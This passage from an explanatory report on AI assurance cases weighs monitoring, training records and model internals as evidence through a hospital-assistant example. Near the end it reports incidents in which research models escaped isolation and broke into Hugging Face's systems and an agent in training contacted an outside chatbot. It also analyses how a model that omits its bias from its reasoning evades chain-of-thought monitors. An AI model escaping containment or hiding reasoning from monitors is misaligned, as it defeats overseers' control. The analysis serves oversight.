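Claim D as worded would not qualify for the pilot either, because the developer has to state a claim that a verifier can settle using a test set. The hospital's narrower claim about swapped supplier names would qualify.

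### Whether internal evidence can persuade

In Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that an alarming finding from a model's internals would probably not persuade enough people to take costly action, such as withdrawing the model. Greenblatt imagines a well-supported method that examines the internals and finds that a proposed action would have terrible consequences, and that this is unlikely to be an accident. If people cannot see how the action would cause harm, even after an explanation, most will not act on the finding.

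Greenblatt concludes that evidence of misalignment must rest at least partly on behaviour that many people can understand. Examining the model's internals could still help investigators find an input on which the model does something plainly wrong. If a feature representing one supplier became unusually active in questions about tenders, the hospital could ask more such questions and show its board any biased answers. Investigators would have to avoid searching so aggressively that they could make any model look bad.

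Internal evidence can also support one interpretation of a bad action over another, or help developers test ways to remove a fault. A company could commit in advance to act on a particular result. For example, the hospital's contract could require the developer to investigate if a reading exceeds one of the pilot's fixed thresholds.

The argument is about what will persuade people, which can differ from what is true, and better explanations of internal methods might change what persuades them. It also applies mainly to alarming findings. A developer that wants to reassure the hospital by examining the model's internals and finding no problem has no incriminating behaviour to show, so how much the result should reassure the hospital depends on how often the method would have missed a real problem.

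### Why internals rarely reveal where training data came from

Internal methods have a more basic limitation for claim B, that the training data contained no patient records. The weights reflect what the model learned but do not normally identify the source. For example, a probe might show that the assistant represents details of a particular patient's illness, but the assistant could have learned them from the patient's record, a published case report, or text from another model trained on either one.

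Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning can help narrow down what the training data was about. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which an AI agent compared activations before and after narrow fine-tuning, and inferred the subject of the training data much more accurately than agents that only prompted the model. An auditor might use this method to learn that the fine-tuning data concerned hospital discharge letters. But the auditor would need saved copies of the model from before and after fine-tuning, and would still not know whether the letters were real or invented. Finding the influence of one letter among the trillions of tokens used in pretraining would be far harder.

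The same comparison could show that a tendency to agree with users grew during reinforcement learning, which would count against claim C, that training did not reward agreement. The comparison would not show whether the developer rewarded agreement directly or rewarded something that usually went with it. If two different training runs end in identical weights, as in the earlier example, every internal test of the finished models will give the same result for both.

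## Combining the evidence in one assurance case

No single kind of evidence is enough to support all four of the hospital's claims, so the hospital has to combine the monitoring record, the developer's files and findings about the model's internals, and decide how much each should count. Safety engineers have argued for decades about how to do this, mostly for software in aircraft, medical devices and nuclear power plants.

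### The dispute over process and product

Software fails because of mistakes in its specification or design, whereas hardware often fails because parts wear out at rates engineers can measure. Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010), in *Software safety*, cite an estimate that testing before release can demonstrate failure rates only as low as one per 1,000 to 10,000 hours, which is far too high for the most critical aircraft software. Standards such as IEC 61508 and the aviation guidelines are meant to make up the difference with rules about the development process, which are stricter when the consequences of failure are more serious.

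Following such rules gives some confidence in the developer's work, but it doesn't establish a failure rate, and the aviation guidelines warn against inferring one. Habli and colleagues also cite a review by McDermid, who found that the evidence did not support the assumption that stricter processes produce software that fails less often, though McDermid did not consider this conclusive. Similarly, an AI developer can follow its data-filtering procedure exactly and still leave patient records in the training data.

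Wassyng, Maibaum and Lawford (2010), in *On Software Certification*, argue that regulators should mainly measure the product. Regulators already do this for baby walkers. They publish specific tests, such as how much force it takes to tip the walker over, and run them independently, rather than certifying the walker by reviewing the manufacturer's design process and test plan. Wassyng and colleagues find it strange that a pacemaker's software is instead judged by generic rules about process.

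Product tests have limits too. Tipping tests on a stationary walker cannot show whether a baby will fall down the stairs in it, so later standards added tests with a moving walker. Canada eventually banned baby walkers because even a well-made one could be dangerous.

Their example from nuclear power shows how closely the two kinds of evidence can depend on each other. In 1988, the Canadian regulator was deciding whether to license the Darlington nuclear station, which had the country's first software-controlled shutdown system. It required mathematical proofs that the software was correct, and received more than twenty large binders of them. It granted the licence but ordered a complete redesign to make the software easier to maintain. For the redesign, the company built a new development process around producing such proofs and asked the regulator to comment in advance on the planned deliverables.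 The second licensing went smoothly. The regulator mostly judged the deliverables, but they were available only because the company had designed its process to produce them.

Product evidence also depends on process evidence, because someone has to show which product it describes. Guerra and Sheridan (2014), in *Compliance with Standards or Claim-based Justification?*, compare two digital measuring instruments whose makers cannot supply full development records. One maker worked carefully but lost or archived the files, so tests and years of reliable use can make up for much of what is missing. The other worked haphazardly and did not track versions, so although its test results may look just as good, nobody can say which version they apply to. The hospital would have the same problem if the developer had replaced the model in June without recording the change, because the 3 million conversations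 would then come from two different models.

### Giving each item of evidence a role

One way to join the two approaches is to start from the claim and identify how each item of evidence supports it. In *Software Safety Arguments*, Weaver, McDermid and Kelly call evidence direct if it shows that a safety goal has been met, and backing if it shows that the direct evidence is sound. For claim A, that dangerous advice is rare, the monitoring record is direct evidence. The change logs are backing, because they show that the model stayed the same and the monitor stayed on.

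Weaver and colleagues expect direct evidence to come from the product, which makes sense for claims about how a system behaves. But claims B and C are about how the developer made the model, so the training files and reward scores are the direct evidence for them. If the hospital always gave product evidence more weight, it would weigh the evidence wrongly for half of its claims.

Hawkins and Kelly, in *A Structured Approach to Selecting and Justifying Software Safety Evidence*, propose three questions for any item of evidence:

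- Can this type of evidence support this claim?
- Can this particular item support it?
- Can the item be trusted?

Claim B is about training data, so a monitoring record fails the first question. A record from adult wards fails the second if the claim is about children. A record fails the third if the monitor was switched off for a month.

Hawkins and Kelly answer the third question by going through everything that went into producing the item, including people, tools, instructions and inputs, and asking what would happen if each were missing or wrong. For the hospital's trial of planted errors, they would ask whether the person who wrote the errors also built the monitor, because that person might unconsciously choose errors that the monitor is good at catching.

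Some parts of the process need less scrutiny than others. Hawkins, Richardson and Kelly, in *Using Process Models in System Assurance*, note that a tool needs less trust if another step would catch its mistakes. For instance, if pharmacists check every planted error before the trial, the reliability of the program that generated the errors matters less.

### The two legs of British nuclear practice

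British nuclear regulators require both kinds of evidence when a safety system depends heavily on software. Their principles, which Guerra and Sheridan describe, divide the case into two "legs". The first is production excellence, for which the developer has to show good design practice, a quality assurance programme and tests that cover every function of the system. The second is independent confidence-building, in which a team independent of the supplier checks the finished software, the process that produced it and the test programme.

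The legs therefore differ mainly in who does the work. Both can include process and product evidence, and Guerra and Sheridan argue that the first leg needs both kinds even for systems with modest reliability targets. How thorough each leg needs to be depends on how reliable the system has to be. For a modest target, the second leg might consist of tests at installation, data on earlier use and evidence of the manufacturer's reputation.

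If the first leg has a weakness, the developer has to compensate with a measure aimed at that weakness. This rule is useful for AI. A developer with no inventory of its training data might compensate by searching the stored training files, but not by collecting another million clean conversations.

Guerra and Sheridan also describe a method for components that nobody can inspect properly, such as an ordinary office computer. Engineers work out how the component could fail and how that would affect the surrounding system, then add controls to limit the damage. They typically use this method where the target is no stricter than one failure in ten demands, so it is not a substitute for strong evidence in a critical role.

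The hospital could apply the same idea to claim D. Its assistant could recommend drugs by their generic names and leave the choice of manufacturer to the pharmacy. A hidden preference for a supplier would then do little harm where several companies make the same drug, even if nobody detected the preference. It could still do harm where the assistant chooses between two patented drugs.

### Weighing the evidence

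In Assurance 2.0, their framework for assurance cases, Bloomfield and Rushby use the likelihood ratio to ask whether evidence separates a claim from its negation. They also give a measure from the philosophers Kemeny and Oppenheim that is easier to read at a glance:

weight = (P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

The weight is 1 if the evidence could occur only when the claim is true, 0 if it is equally likely either way, and −1 if it could occur only when the claim is false. The examples from earlier sections give very different weights for the same clean record, if a model for which the claim is true always leaves a clean record:

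| What the clean record has to rule out | P(clean record) if it is the case | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous advice once per million conversations, perfect monitor | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Patient records in training, with a 5% chance of a recognisable one appearing | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| A preference for one supplier whose trigger never occurred | 1 | 0 |

Asking about the negation can also expose a badly worded fact. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, a report states that a system "passed N tests". An unreliable system would also pass N tests eventually if nobody counted its failures. The report has to state that the system passed N tests in succession and that nobody observed any other failures. The hospital should likewise state that its 3 million conversations were consecutive and that it left none out. If it had started the count after a bad week in January, the same number would be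 much weaker evidence.

The next step is to combine confidence in several claims. If a conclusion follows from independent claims, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the confidence in each. For three claims, each 95 per cent likely to be true, the result is 0.95³, or about 86 per cent. A more cautious method adds up the doubts, which gives 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 per cent doubt and therefore at least 85 per cent confidence. Both methods give low figures when there are many claims. With twenty such claims, multiplying gives only 36 per cent confidence if they are independent, while the cautious method gives 100 per cent doubt and therefore no guaranteed minimum confidence above zero.

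These figures are useful for finding weak points, but they can seem more precise than they are. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study by Graydon and Holloway, who examined 12 proposals for calculating confidence in assurance cases. They showed that all 12 could give implausible results by varying the examples in the proposals.

### Recording the doubts

Bloomfield and Rushby want the case to include a record of every potential defeater and what the team did about it. A useful entry would include which step the defeater threatens, what the team found when it investigated, and whether it rejected the defeater, changed the case or accepted the doubt. Under their standard, the team must have dealt with every doubt it identified, and no credible doubt that would change the conclusion may remain. Small doubts can stay if the team has examined and consciously accepted them.

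A list of defeaters is only as good as the search behind it. If the hospital's case rests on the premise that these are the only ways the monitor can fail, that premise needs its own evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest marking the gap with a visible placeholder in the argument until that evidence exists. They also suggest having a separate team build a countercase, which argues that the claim is false. This team has an easier job than the one building the case, because it needs only one strong defeater.

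The number of resolved defeaters can be a misleading measure of progress. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a notation in which 9|12 means that a team has resolved 9 of the 12 defeaters it identified. Confidence should rise as the team resolves more, but the notation doesn't define by how much. One of the remaining three could be "the trigger is not on our list", which would be enough on its own to defeat claim D.

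*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to a case about AI and cyberattacks. One claim in the case is that incident monitoring detects all novel attacks within one day. This claim covers both detection and timing, and the paper finds a defeater, or reason for doubt, about the timing. If such a doubt is significant and nobody can remove or reduce it, the case fails to establish its top claim. An assessor could weigh only the evidence on detection, but would then have to remove "within one day" from the claim.

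### What each kind of evidence can show

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) describes how failures arise. A gap in the training data, for example, leaves a weakness in the model. Certain inputs expose the weakness, and the model makes an error. The error becomes a safety failure if nothing later in the system catches it. Burton developed this account for systems such as pedestrian recognition, but it also fits the hospital's assistant. Training records can provide evidence about the original cause, the model's internals about the weakness, and monitoring about the errors.

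Burton considers measured failure rates insufficient on their own in most cases, because nobody knows exactly how often the inputs that expose a weakness will occur in use. The table shows how the other kinds of evidence can help and where they cannot.

| Property | Monitoring record | Documents and training records | Internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour rate in known use | Can settle an upper limit, if the monitor is sound | Can suggest a rate from tests before release | Can suggest which failures the monitor misses |
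| Data inclusion | Can settle it if the model recites a long, unpredictable passage that nobody gave it | Can settle it if the item is in the verified training files | Can suggest that the model learned the content, but not from which source |
| Data exclusion | Hardly touches it | Can settle it if the files are complete and a search would find the item; otherwise can suggest it | Hardly touches it |
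| Reward signals | Can suggest which reward to examine | Can settle what the rewards favoured, if the scores are complete | Can suggest that a tendency grew during training |
| Learned goal | Can suggest one, where different goals lead to different actions | Can suggest which goals training failed to separate | Can suggest what influences the model's choices |
| Latent disposition | Can settle that it exists if it shows itself; does not touch it if the trigger never occurs | Can suggest it, for instance through suspicious training examples | Can suggest where to look |
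| Soundness of the monitor | Does not touch it, since a monitor that is off also leaves a clean record | Can settle when it was on and how many planted errors it caught | Can suggest that the model leaves things out of its written reasoning |

"Settle" here means to establish beyond reasonable doubt, not to prove. In several cells, the evidence can support a claim but not its opposite, as the rows on data inclusion and exclusion show.

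None of the three kinds of evidence in the table settles the learned goal, but all three can narrow it down. A claim about how the model behaves in stated situations is usually easier to support than one about what it is trying to achieve. The internals column has no "settle" entries because present methods have had mixed results in tests such as AuditBench, and this could change as they improve.

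The columns are also most useful in sequence. For example, OpenAI's monitoring of goblins suggested which reward to examine, and its training records then showed what that reward favoured.

The table has no column for deliberate tests because they are behavioural evidence but not part of the monitoring record. They can settle some questions that ordinary use leaves open. A canary planted in advance can show that a text was in the training data, and swapping suppliers' names can put an upper bound on favouritism in the situations tested.

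### When two sources share a flaw

Combining evidence helps most when the sources fail for different reasons. Suppose the hospital uses two checks for a hidden preference. A monitor reads the assistant's chain of thought in ordinary use, and an AI auditor questions the assistant and also reads its chain of thought. Each check has a 0.2 probability of missing a biased assistant, and an impartial one always passes both.

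If the checks are independent, the probability that both miss a biased assistant is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. Passing both then gives a likelihood ratio of 1/0.04, or 25, in favour of impartiality.

Now suppose that most of the misses have a common cause. With a probability of 0.15, training has taught the biased assistant never to mention the supplier in its reasoning, and both checks miss it. Otherwise, each check misses it independently with a probability of about 0.059. Each check on its own still has a miss rate of 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.059, or 0.2, exactly as before. But the probability that both miss is now

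0.15 + 0.85 × 0.059² ≈ 0.153

and the likelihood ratio is only about 6.5.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Confidence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 5 | 83% |
| Two checks that share the flaw | 6.5 | 87% |
| Two independent checks | 25 | 96% |

The second check adds very little if it shares the flaw, and even a hundred such checks could not raise the ratio above 1/0.15, or about 6.7. Replacing one of them with a test that compares only the assistant's final recommendations would be much more useful, because that test doesn't depend on what the assistant writes in its reasoning.

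Each check's miss rate is 0.2 in both situations, so an assessor cannot tell them apart by miss rates alone and has to ask why each check would fail. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian network, a diagram of which probabilities depend on which others, for cases like this. They advise using it mainly to try out different assumptions, not to produce a final figure.

Overlap in what the sources cover causes a similar problem. Weaver and colleagues point out that two items of evidence that each cover half of a goal may not together cover all of it. Suppose the hospital wants to catch overdoses, wrong drugs, missed allergies and missed interactions. If its monitor checks for overdoses and wrong drugs, and its pharmacists check for overdoses and missed allergies, neither checks for missed interactions.

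### The completed hospital case

Suppose the hospital has done most of what the earlier sections recommended. Its developer has agreed to an outside audit, and the hospital has tested its monitor and the assistant. The table lists the four original claims and what happened to each.

| Claim | Evidence | Main defeater | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A.** Dangerous dosing advice occurs in fewer than one conversation in a million | 3 million consecutive clean conversations; the monitor caught at least 900 of 1,000 planted errors of each kind | The monitor misses some errors, which raises the limit to about 1.1 in a million | Narrowly unsupported |
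| **B.** There were no patient records in the training data | The inventory lists no collection of patient records; the filter removed 990 of 1,000 invented ones | About 1 per cent of any stray records would pass the filter | Unsupported |
| **C.** Training did not reward the model for agreeing with users | An audit of 1,000 pairs of scored answers to mistaken users | The agreeing answer scored higher in 40 pairs | False |
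| **D.** The model has no concealed tendency to favour one drug supplier | 6,000 comparisons with suppliers' names swapped, covering 20 suppliers and 50 conditions, with no change in the recommendation | The trigger may not be among the 50 conditions | Unsupported |

The evidence reveals nothing alarming, but it does not support any of the claims as the hospital first wrote them, only more modest ones. Hawkins and Kelly list changing the claim as one legitimate way to deal with weak evidence, provided the team checks how the change affects the rest of the argument.

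**Claim A** needs only a slightly higher number and a clearer scope: *On adult wards, with this version of the assistant and the present mix of questions, dangerous advice of the kinds we tested for occurs in fewer than two conversations in a million.* The higher limit makes the claim much safer. The hospital can conclude from the planted errors that the monitor's sensitivity is at least 0.88. At that sensitivity, a clean record would have a probability of only about 0.5 per cent if the true rate were two in a million. The claim would stay within its 95 per cent limit even if the sensitivity were as low as 0.5. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the same trade-off, where an assessor who is 90 per cent confident of a demanding claim may be 99 per cent confident of an easier one.

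**Claim B** has to describe what the developer did: *The developer's inventory, which an auditor compared with the training files, contains no collection of patient records, and the developer's filter removes at least 98 per cent of records like those we tested.* The hospital can no longer tell patients that none of their records went into the model. The main remaining doubt is that some of the synthetic data may have come from another company's model that had learned from patient records. The hospital should list this as an unresolved defeater until the developer names the other model and provides the same evidence for it.

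**Claim C** becomes two claims. The first is about training: *When the user was mistaken, the audited reward signals scored the agreeing answer higher in no more than 6 per cent of cases.* To support it, the auditor also drew 300 scoring events at random and found no grader missing from the developer's list. The second is about the assistant's behaviour. Pharmacists found 200 stored conversations in which a nurse had made a mistake, and the assistant had corrected the nurse in all of them. The hospital can therefore say: *The assistant goes along with mistakes like these in no more than 1.5 per cent of cases.* The second claim is more relevant to patients, and the first helps explain why it might continue to hold.

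**Claim D** now covers only what the hospital tested: *For each of these 20 suppliers, swapping the supplier's name changes the recommendation in no more than 2 per cent of questions, averaged over these 50 conditions.* With 300 comparisons per supplier, the rule of three gives a limit of 1 per cent for each. But each of those limits has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, and across 20 suppliers those chances add up to 100 per cent. To keep the total at 5 per cent, the hospital can allow each limit only a 0.25 per cent chance of being wrong, which raises the limit to 2 per cent.

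The average could still hide a preference that appears under a single condition. The hospital made only six comparisons for each combination of supplier and condition. It would have caught an assistant that always favoured a supplier during a shortage, for example, but one that did so 30 per cent of the time would have had about a 12 per cent chance (0.7⁶) of passing all six comparisons. Using generic names wherever possible addresses this doubt better than more testing.

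The hospital's board still has to decide whether the reworded claims are good enough. A rate of two in a million would mean about six dangerous answers in the next 3 million conversations. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many of them a nurse or pharmacist would catch, and on how often staff make such errors without the assistant. The board can judge this more easily if it is told to expect up to six dangerous answers than if it is told only that the assistant is safe.

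### Events that should reopen the case

The hospital's reworded claims depend on conditions that can change, such as the mix of questions and the version of the model. A dynamic safety case is one that its owners keep up to date while the system is in use. They link the argument's premises to things they can observe, and decide in advance which observations will require them to review the argument. Monitoring can then provide evidence for one claim and also show when the argument for another no longer applies.

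| Event | What it affects | What the hospital should do |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor stops, or covers fewer conversations | The count behind claim A | Leave the affected period out of the count and find out why nobody noticed sooner |
| The developer changes the model, or the hospital changes its instructions or tools | Both behavioural claims and claim D; if the model changed, also B and the training part of C | Restart the counts, unless tests show that the change makes no difference |
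| A new ward or a new kind of question appears | The assumption that future use resembles past use | Treat the new use as a separate claim with its own count |
| Someone finds dangerous advice that the monitor missed | The rate in claim A and the monitor's sensitivity | Repeat the trial with planted errors like the one it missed |
| The assistant recites what looks like a real patient's record | Claim B | Preserve the conversation and ask the developer to search the training files |
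| A supplier dispute or tender begins that is not among the 50 conditions | The scope of claim D | Repeat the name-swapping test under the new condition |

The hospital can also work out in advance how many genuine alerts would make a claim fail. With a sensitivity of 0.88, one genuine alert would raise the limit in claim A from 1.1 to 1.8 in a million, which is still below two. A second would raise it to 2.4, and the claim would fail. The hospital should still investigate the first case, because it may reveal a cause that makes others likely. If the hospital knows beforehand that a second case would require it to withdraw the claim, it will be less tempted to explain that case away.

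The hospital's own monitoring will never reveal some of the most important defeaters, such as a grader having had access to the chain of thought, a dataset missing from the inventory, or a backdoor the developer found in a related model. The hospital's contract should therefore require the developer to report such discoveries within a fixed time. It should also set a date for a full review even if no events are reported, since that may only mean that nobody is looking.

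Reopening a case has little effect if the system keeps running unchanged in the meantime, so the hospital needs a fallback for each claim. For instance, if the monitor fails, pharmacists could check every dose until it works again.

### How AI developers use safety cases in 2026

AI companies have begun to adopt these methods, mainly to address the risks of training and using their most advanced models. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI treats that as a long-term aim because each new level of capability brings complex behaviour that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

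The guidelines resemble several of the practices described above. According to 卜's Chinese news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the documentation has to cover how the company tries to prevent misaligned behaviour through training, and how it contains and monitors the model. Another member of the team then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk independently, and writes a dissent report, to which the training team has to respond. This is similar to Bloomfield and Rushby's countercase. Any of the senior leaders who review the documentation, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can veto the run.

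The guidelines also specify what should reopen a case. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate it, such as a new security vulnerability, the company must have a plan to pause all affected training at once. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert within a set time, the affected run should pause automatically. OpenAI also wants logs of its agents' activity that nobody can alter, and wants auditors to have enough access to check whether the case is valid. OpenAI was still implementing these recommendations when it published them.

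By the British nuclear standard, most of this belongs to the first leg, because the author of the dissent report and the leaders with a veto all work for the company that wants to train the model. A dissenter inside the company may know better than an outsider where to look, but only the auditors could provide independent confidence-building, and only if they come from outside the company and can examine the evidence themselves.

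OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, extends the approach from training to release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes its three stages as research, employee use and public release. Before a model moves to the next stage, a safety review must assess the model and the safeguards around it. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or hold back the release.

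Each stage relies on different evidence. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating and monitoring the model to prevent harm, and does not count on its alignment, meaning that it behaves as its developers intend. When employees start using the model for real work, it gains access to the internet and the company's code, so isolation offers less protection and the case depends more on alignment tests, filters and monitoring. After public release, OpenAI adds investigations of suspicious use across many accounts. The case for the research stage therefore does not depend on the learned goal, the property in the map that no evidence can settle, but the cases for the later stages have to depend on it more.

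OpenAI changed these requirements after an incident revealed a defeater. In July, research models got around their isolation during a security evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models, and it now monitors them in nearly all internal and external use.

On 20 September, soon after the new monitoring began, an agent in training exploited a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but stopping the run took two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two independent barriers. The incident is good evidence that the monitor can catch this kind of escape quickly,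 but weak evidence that it catches all escapes, because the company's report would not include an escape that nobody detected.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company meets Californian and EU requirements. It applies to models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to models it uses internally. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the framework defines risk tiers, monitoring requirements and incident response processes for highly capable models.

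In its risk reports, Anthropic also argues from evidence to a stated conclusion about risk. METR's checklist of the assumptions behind one of these reports worked much like a list of potential defeaters.

*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes OpenAI's proposal that developers agree on common requirements. Each company would have to show that its safeguards are adequate before its models pass an agreed level of capability. The first check would concern how well people can monitor the model. The proposal does not yet specify the capability level or what a company would have to show to pass.
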